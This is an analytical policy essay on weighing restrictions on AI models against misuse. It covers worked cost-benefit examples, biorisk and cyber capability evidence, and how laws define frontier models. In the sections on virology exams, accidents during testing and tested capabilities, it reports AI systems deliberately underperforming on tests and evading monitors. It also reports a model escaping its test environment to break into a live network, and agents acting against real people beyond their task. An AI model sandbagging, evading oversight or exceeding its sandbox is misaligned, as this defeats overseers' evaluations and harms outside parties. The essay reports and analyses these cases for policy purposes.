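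The 2023 paper's written definition of the Targetedness Ratio mistakenly inverts its formula. The definition divides the percentage decrease in use value by the percentage decrease in harm from misuse, so a better-targeted restriction would score lower. Because the paper treats a higher ratio as better, the formula is the version to use.

The "% false positives" in the formula, written here as *f*, has to mean the share of all legitimate uses that the restriction catches. People sometimes use similar language for the share of alarms that are false, but that share depends on how many legitimate uses there are, which the Value Ratio already takes into account.

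### A worked example

Suppose people use a model a million times a year for legitimate purposes, and each use is worth $10. They also misuse it 100 times a year, and each misuse costs $50,000. Legitimate use is then worth $10 million a year and misuse costs $5 million, so the Value Ratio is 0.5.

A filter that stops 80 percent of misuses and 1 percent of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 80 and an overall score of 40. Withdrawing the model stops all uses, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and it scores 0.5. The filter is clearly good and withdrawal is clearly bad. But the filter blocks 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 80 misuses, or 125 per misuse, so users who saw only the refusals might reasonably think it was terrible. The filter still scores well because one misuse does as much harm as 5,000 legitimate uses do good.

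Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone will use the model to cause a disaster costing $100 billion. On average this adds $100 million a year to the harm from misuse, and withdrawal scores 10.5. But if any misuser, including the one who would cause the disaster, has a 95 percent chance of being able to use an equivalent model instead, withdrawal prevents only a twentieth of the harm and scores about 0.5 again. This last step extends Anderljung and Hazell's formula, which has no separate term for substitutes.

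| Restriction | Harm prevented per year | Use value lost per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $4 million | $100,000 | 40 |
| Withdrawal | $5 million | $10 million | 0.5 |
| Withdrawal, with a risk of disaster | $105 million | $10 million | 10.5 |
| Withdrawal, with a risk of disaster and 95% of misusers switching | $5.25 million | $10 million | about 0.5 |

Legitimate users may also be able to switch. If 95 percent of them can do so without losing anything, withdrawal costs only $500,000 and again scores 10.5. So substitutes weaken the case for a restriction only if misusers can switch more easily than everyone else. That seems plausible for professional criminals, who don't need a legal department's approval to use an unfamiliar foreign model. It is less obvious for amateurs, who may not know how to run one.

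As other developers catch up, more misusers will be able to switch to their models, so a restriction mostly delays misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner proposes using that time to build defences. A fuller calculation would therefore count the harm prevented only until the capability spreads, plus any harm the new defences prevent later.

The restriction with the highest score is not always the best one. If the filter also stopped 80 percent of the risk of disaster, it would prevent $84 million of harm for $100,000 and score 840, compared with 10.5 for withdrawal. But withdrawing the model would prevent another $21 million of harm for an extra $9.9 million, which is worth it on these numbers. Someone choosing between restrictions should therefore compare the extra harm each stricter one prevents with its extra cost. A filter may well also stop a determined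 terrorist less often than an ordinary fraudster.

The example describes a small model. If a popular model's legitimate use were worth $10 billion a year and everything else stayed the same, withdrawal would have a Targetedness Ratio of about 0.01. The filter would score only 0.84, because losing 1 percent of the uses would cost $100 million. A developer of a popular model therefore has to keep false alarms extremely rare. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If a filter could eliminate 85 percent of its false alarms and still catch the same misuse, its ratio would rise almost sevenfold. The filter on the popular model would then score 5.6 and be well worth having.

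### Three cases from 2023

Anderljung and Hazell apply their framework to predicting toxins, making harmful images and spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular victim. They argue each case without calculating scores. Their judgements concern the models and defences of 2023.

The toxin case fits the conditions best. Researchers used a drug-discovery model to list more than 40,000 potential toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A chemical attack could happen almost anywhere, so defending against it is hard, and the harm could be severe. A provider that offered such a model only through a service could limit the most toxic results to approved researchers and log each user's requests. However, the researchers built their model from public data and software, so others could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell still think it is worth reducing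 the number of people who can cause harm, but they expect other controls, such as screening by companies that make chemicals to order, to matter more.

Anderljung and Hazell are sceptical of image-generation filters that check the words in a request. Such a filter may block a picture of somebody swimming the breast stroke but allow "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid". They expect most such filters to raise many more false alarms than correct ones. They prefer invisible watermarks, which help social media companies recognise a generated image and label or remove it. A watermark does not stop anyone from making a harmful picture, but it makes interventions later in the Misuse Chain more effective and barely affects legitimate users.

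The case for restricting what a model can write is weakest for spear phishing, whose messages look like ordinary business email. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Anderljung and Hazell think the best defence may be to scan incoming mail, whether or not a machine wrote it. They also considered detecting AI-written text, but the tools were poor. An OpenAI classifier recognised 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. As a filter against machine-written phishing, it would have had a Targetedness Ratio of less than 3, compared with 80 for the filter in the worked example. Anderljung and Hazell also suggest that model providers record suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them.

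None of this would bother most users much. But a provider can record requests and investigate accounts only if people use the model through its service.

### Unknown probabilities

The formula depends on probabilities, and for the worst harms nobody knows them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is one of the more detailed attempts to estimate them. It covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have various levels of training, and what share of them could make a virus, could avoid being stopped, and would want to try. He then estimates how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. Next, he supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make influenza virus and helps attackers to plan.

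Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. But the 90 percent range for the 14,000 deaths is 1,200 to 305,000. If the harm prevented were proportional to these figures, a restriction that scored 10 on the central estimate would score a little under 1 at the bottom of the range and more than 200 at the top. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimates and gave broadly similar medians, but they had already read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have influenced them.

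Forecasters who had not seen that reasoning also disagreed widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one from a laboratory accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, so even forecasters within that range could differ by a factor of 200. The forecasters then learned that, in a trial, access to AI had not measurably helped novices with laboratory work. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent and the range narrowed noticeably, so better evidence can reduce the disagreement.

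Another panel can give very different estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, if things continued as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The earlier panel's estimate of 0.3 percent a year is about 1.5 percent over five years. The two surveys asked about different events, and a loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. Still, whether a government restricts a model might depend on which panel's estimates it uses.

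Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to propose a number. They did calculate expected harm for cyberattacks, but described their inputs as illustrative. Even the current damage from cybercrime is uncertain. They used an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

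Even when people disagree about the probability of a disaster, they can calculate how high it would have to be for a restriction to be worthwhile. In the worked example, withdrawing the small specialised model costs $10 million and prevents $5 million of ordinary misuse. If nobody can switch to another model, preventing a $100 billion disaster makes up the other $5 million if the disaster's annual probability is 1 in 20,000. For the popular model worth $10 billion, the probability would have to be about 1 in 10. People who cannot agree on the probability may still agree that it lies between these two figures, and therefore that the small model should be withdrawn and the popular one kept, perhaps with better filters.

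### Harms so large that they dominate the sum

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggests that the damage from a cyberattack is probably fat-tailed, so rare catastrophes account for a substantial part of the average. Righetti found the same pattern in estimates of how many people an engineered epidemic would kill. Most of the averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when epidemics that killed more than 100 million people were excluded.

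This also affects the interpretation of Righetti's headline number of 14,000 deaths a year, which appears to be the median of the report's simulations. Multiplying the annual chance of 1.05 percent by the report's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 26,000. The median reasonably summarizes what a forecaster believes, but calculating expected harm requires the mean, which is higher when the worst outcomes are extreme.

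The danger is that someone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a bigger disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion adds as much to the expected loss as a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 billion. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a million from one in ten million, yet in the worked example that difference would change the score for withdrawal from 10.5 to 1.5.

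*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount. A government could decide, for example, to tolerate no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing over $100 billion. It would not have to estimate how far losses might exceed $100 billion. But such a rule doesn't account for what people lose when they can no longer use the model, so it can't replace weighing the harm against the benefits of legitimate use.

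Benefits can have fat tails too. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might also help someone else stop one, and a calculation that includes only the first possibility will be biased towards restriction. Anderljung and Hazell's formula allows for this, because the value of use includes its wider benefits, but these are at least as hard to estimate as the disasters.

### Who pays and who benefits

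The formula adds up dollars without regard to who gains or loses them. With the filter in the worked example, legitimate users lose 10,000 requests worth $10 each, and 80 victims avoid losing $50,000 each. Most people would probably accept that, but a restriction is harder to accept when it harms the people it is supposed to protect. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raises this worry about the limits on Fable 5. If a hospital loses the model it used to find flaws in its systems, and criminals attack it with another model, the damage would make up most of the restriction's cost, and an analyst should count it along with the lost subscription fee.

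The people who decide on restrictions also have reasons to give some harms and benefits more weight than others. A developer earns money from legitimate use and bears little of the harm from misuse, so it has an incentive to restrict too little. An official may have the opposite incentive, because voters will blame someone who allowed a disaster but won't notice a medicine that nobody developed. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible for dealing with them. The harm would therefore mostly be estimated by people other than those most exposed to it.

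Foreign users have even less influence. The American order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals, and US officials had little political reason to care what those users lost.

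## How dangerous are current models, and how is that measured?

Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year assumes that AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make influenza virus. Nobody can ethically test that directly, but researchers can get fairly close. Some give the model an exam. Others run randomised trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. In computer security, testers can let the model attack a simulated network, and investigators can study attacks that criminals and spies have carried out with AI.

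All of these methods can mislead. An exam measures what a model knows, which is dangerous only if somebody can put the knowledge to use. Trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with their other tools, but the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear. A simulated network often has no security staff to notice an intruder. Records of real attacks cover only those that someone has detected and linked to AI, and they are little help in predicting the first attack of its kind. This last problem is worst in biology, where a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

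### Virology exams

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. In the usual version, a candidate must pick the correct statements from a list, so lucky guesses are rare. Anterola and colleagues report that frontier models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. A 2024 model in their comparison scored about 30 percent.

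The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers tests of a model called Beam. A model that outscores virologists on it has therefore shown knowledge relevant to misuse, but not the ability to carry out that misuse. Scores from different reports also may not be comparable. Beam's testers, for example, left out the 172 of the full test's 279 questions that need images.

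Low scores are also hard to interpret. Anterola and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may then underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could underperform on purpose without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. A high score is therefore better evidence of a capability than a low score is of its absence.

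### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real biology laboratory. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had no AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

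The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). AI made no detectable difference to this measure, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

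The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect ran from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. At the top of that range, about 17 percent of people with AI would have finished. That is nearly 11 percentage points more than in the other group, and close to what Righetti assumed for science graduates. So the trial does not refute his assumption, but it doesn't support it either, because the tasks were easier than a real attempt would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project.

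Most of the secondary results slightly favoured AI. In the task of growing human cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. All the trial's results are compatible with a modest benefit, but there is very little evidence in them that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into virologists.

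One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would welcome a reassuring result. However, the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design.

### Good answers, poor results

AI helps beginners do far better on biology tasks that can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial with eight sets of questions and exercises, including the Virology Capabilities Test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet. The trial was small, with ten people from fields such as English and philosophy doing the written tasks, and 47 people with technical backgrounds doing the programming tasks, typically one each.

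Beginners can get good answers to biology questions from a model, at least when somebody else has written the questions. In a laboratory, they have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues found that in one of the tasks the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, mistakes an expert might have caught. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

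Some of the difficulty was also physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more had no more success growing cells. A model can therefore score high on the exam and still provide little uplift, because the exam measures the quality of its advice, and a lack of good advice was only part of what held the beginners back.

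If this explanation is right, AI should help people with some training more than it helps beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that this is true of people with basic university-level biology, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial could not really test this, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The question is worth testing, since someone who wanted to make a biological weapon might well already have a biology degree.

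The trial's models are also more than a year old. Newer models often run with software that lets them plan and use tools, which can make them more capable than the model alone. Anterola and colleagues consider Anthropic's own trials with experts the most relevant evidence because they cover the whole process, but the results can't be compared with other developers' because there is no common standard. Anterola and colleagues' summary describes the uplift in biology from a model released in 2026 as "modest".

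Researchers have demonstrated that models know a lot of virology and help beginners with computer-based biology tasks. The claim that this would help somebody make a weapon is an inference. How much it would help is disputed, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus even on how much uplift would be meaningful.

### Simulated cyberattacks

The evidence is much more direct in computer security, because testers can let a model carry out an entire attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed tests. It gives models short exercises, in which they must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and also has them attack "ranges", which are simulated company networks.

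In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model family that Anthropic has kept to a limited group of users. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to take over an entire simulated network called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

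OpenAI soon had a model of similar ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. That 2.8-point difference means little, since the two figures for Mythos Preview, 73 and 68.6 percent, differ by 4.4 points.

AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from that trend. AISI cannot say how much better, because only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview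 completes all six every time.

To measure stronger models, AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models nevertheless broke in on every run they completed. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

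| Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (April) | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
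| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, but a later version of the same model completed it three times. A test result may therefore be out of date even if the product's name has not changed.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats from AISI's report on Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. One of Windows' own defences was off for technical reasons, the systems lacked the latest security updates, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. AISI tested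 the models' capability but did not measure uplift, which is how much they would help a human attacker.

OpenAI had already classed both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first it had rated so highly. OpenAI applies that label if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. AISI said its results support the classification. Irregular, a company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

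AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other developers' models. The newest Mythos models therefore can't yet be compared with their rivals on this test. The results show that some models can take over a fairly well-built network when nobody is watching it, but whether the same models would succeed against an alert security team can still only be inferred.

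### Accidents during testing

Some of the strongest evidence that models can break into real systems comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Booz Allen, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in cyber defence and describes the incident dramatically, but the break-in is not in doubt.

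This was an accident rather than misuse, but it shows that a model can carry out such an attack outside a simulation. A malicious user could presumably exploit that ability if the safeguards failed. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Those cases are better evidence of careless security than of exceptional skill on the models' part.

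During one of AISI's own cyber tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and set up live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it could resume most of its work. Testers therefore have to choose between a realistic test that may hurt somebody and a safer one that may underestimate the model's capabilities.

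### Attacks that used AI

Criminals and spies have also deliberately used AI for attacks. Booz Allen says that in autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely by itself. For much of 2026, however, warnings of a wave of such attacks went beyond the evidence. Martin wrote in September that software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

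Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using tools that let a model carry out much of a break-in. The developers had intended these tools for organisations to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used one of them against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

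The NCSC said that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. It also called the tools "an uplift in capability", which is consistent if the uplift is in speed and cost. A model can search a network more thoroughly than a person would bother to, and can cheaply do the same to many others. The NCSC added that normal good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now.

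This evidence gives only limited support for restricting the most capable models. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Restricting the newest closed models would not affect attackers who use open ones, though stricter checks on customers might hinder the resellers. A count of AI-assisted attacks also includes some that the same people would have carried out without AI, so it doesn't measure the harm AI has added.

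Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor point to years in which automated tools for finding flaws mostly helped defenders. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. A hospital that lets a model reconfigure its own systems could lose far more from a mistake than an attacker whose model makes one in somebody else's network. The record number of security updates helps only the defenders who install them.

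### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Models can also find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results from work with Mythos Preview. One was an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other was a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, explained that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because anyone could run the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme.

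Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them requires switching to cryptography that uses different mathematics. The companies said that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, are unaffected. Both had expected to take several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

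They did not say which algorithms are weak, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), also said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the NSA warned that the discoveries posed "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

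The two assessments may be compatible. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a working attack, so a weakness may endanger state secrets long before it affects online shopping. But outsiders cannot judge how great the danger is, because the companies withheld which algorithms are weak and how much work an attack would take. They had good reason to, since publishing those details would have helped attackers before most organisations had time to switch algorithms.

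Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and the companies noted in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. None of the published exams or simulated attacks revealed this capability. The companies discovered it through their practice of testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, and the government learned of it from their reports.

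## How can a rule pick out the models to restrict?

A law that restricts dangerous models needs a way to identify them, ideally before anyone has used them to do harm, and developers need to be able to tell whether the law applies to them. Lawmakers can use four main criteria: how much computing went into training the model, how it performs on tests, how big its developer is, and whether an official has decided that the law should cover it.

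### Training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A law can set a threshold for the total number of these operations used to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is six operations per weight for every token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would take about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁵.

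That is more than 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), so the EU's AI Act would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. But the figure is less than 10²⁶, so California's SB 53 would not count the model as a frontier model.

One advantage of compute is that developers know it in advance. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks if it expects a model to reach the threshold, even if it is still planning the training. Test results are available only once there is a model to test. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), a paper on how American law might define such models, says that compute is also easy to verify and harder to manipulate than other technical measures, such as the number of weights.

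The same paper describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute threshold can catch a large model that has no dangerous abilities and miss a small one that has learned a lot about viruses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, addressed the second problem by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. SB 53 has no such threshold and covers only general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to software that only designs proteins, however much compute was used to train it.

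### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the amount they need halves every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year and only 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The later models would be just as dangerous, but a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover them.

As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the law starts to cover models that are no longer remarkable. Lowering the threshold would cover the efficient models that now fall below it, but it would also cover even more ordinary ones.

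Two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 show how hard it is to avoid both errors. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the May 2024 version also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. This would have included models that reached that performance with less computation. The final version replaced that test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded models that had become cheap to train.

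The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations they could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

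### Capability that training compute does not count

Many newer models can work through a problem at length before they answer. The same model may fail a problem with a minute of computing but solve it with an hour, and the training total doesn't include this computing. AISI thought that a bigger computing budget might improve OpenAI's results on its Zero Energy network. The European Commission accepts that some models below its threshold may pose systemic risks, for instance because of "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. A law could also count computing at run time, but this differs between users and can change after release, so it is little help in deciding whether to release a model.

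Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Curl (2025) points out in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the student can rival the teacher with far less compute of its own. A company that distils its own frontier model would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, but the model it sells might not be a frontier model. A rival that distils the same teacher through an API might escape the law altogether. Curl suggests that California may have to count the teacher's compute too, although outsiders often won't know how much that was.

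Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, causes a similar problem because SB 53 seems to count the compute that went into the original model. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's compute, so neither Airbnb nor California could easily tell whether it had. But if the law ignored the original model's compute, firms could fine-tune very capable open models and sell them with little oversight.

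The EU's guidelines address this with a threshold based on the size of the modification. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original compute and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Airbnb's customer-service model would almost certainly be exempt. A model retrained with little compute to remove its safeguards might also be exempt, although the guidelines treat the one-third figure as only indicative.

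### Tested capabilities

A law can avoid these problems by defining the models it restricts by what they can do. Biden's order included such a definition alongside its compute thresholds. It covered large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons, or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. This kind of definition does not become outdated when training becomes more efficient. However, it applies too late to prevent training, and "high levels of performance" is much harder to establish than a number of operations.

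Developers have set the most specific capability thresholds themselves, in documents usually called safety frameworks. A developer names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it would become a serious problem, and says what safeguards it will then require. It tests each new model against that description. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and also during development for one rated "Critical". Under those rules, GPT-6 Astra, which was rated Critical for cybersecurity, would have needed safeguards even if OpenAI had never released it.

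SB 53 requires large developers to have frameworks like this. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to explain how they set and assess capability thresholds, what they do when a model reaches one, and how they review those assessments and responses before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. It does not set the thresholds, so a company that defines the dangerous level as something far beyond its current models can comply without restricting any of them.

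The developer also does most of the testing. SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to outside evaluators and report how much they were involved, but seems to let it use them very little. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party. But the audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law, so the auditor can check that the developer ran the tests it promised and doesn't have to run its own.

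The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, but its capacity is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit, which would have to cover every model with systemic risk on the European market.

### When a test does not settle the matter

Many tests will neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out, so a capability rule needs a default for uncertain cases. If the rule restricts only models that have proved dangerous, developers benefit from weak tests. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe would restrict some harmless models, because it is very hard to prove that a model cannot do something.

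In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model would. This was the company's own choice, and a competitor with the same results could have decided differently.

EU law partly solves this problem by combining compute and capability. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can contest the presumption of systemic risk by presenting evidence about the model's capabilities. If that evidence is inconclusive, the presumption should stand. Although compute is a poor measure of danger, it is a reasonable way to decide which developers have to provide the evidence.

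A low score is even less convincing from a model that recognises tests, because it may underperform on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra could. A sensible rule would treat a low score as inconclusive unless the testers had tried hard to elicit the model's best performance. They could train it on similar tasks, give it good tools, and check whether it does suspiciously worse than its predecessor or than it does in ordinary work. These steps would make deliberate failure harder but wouldn't rule it out.

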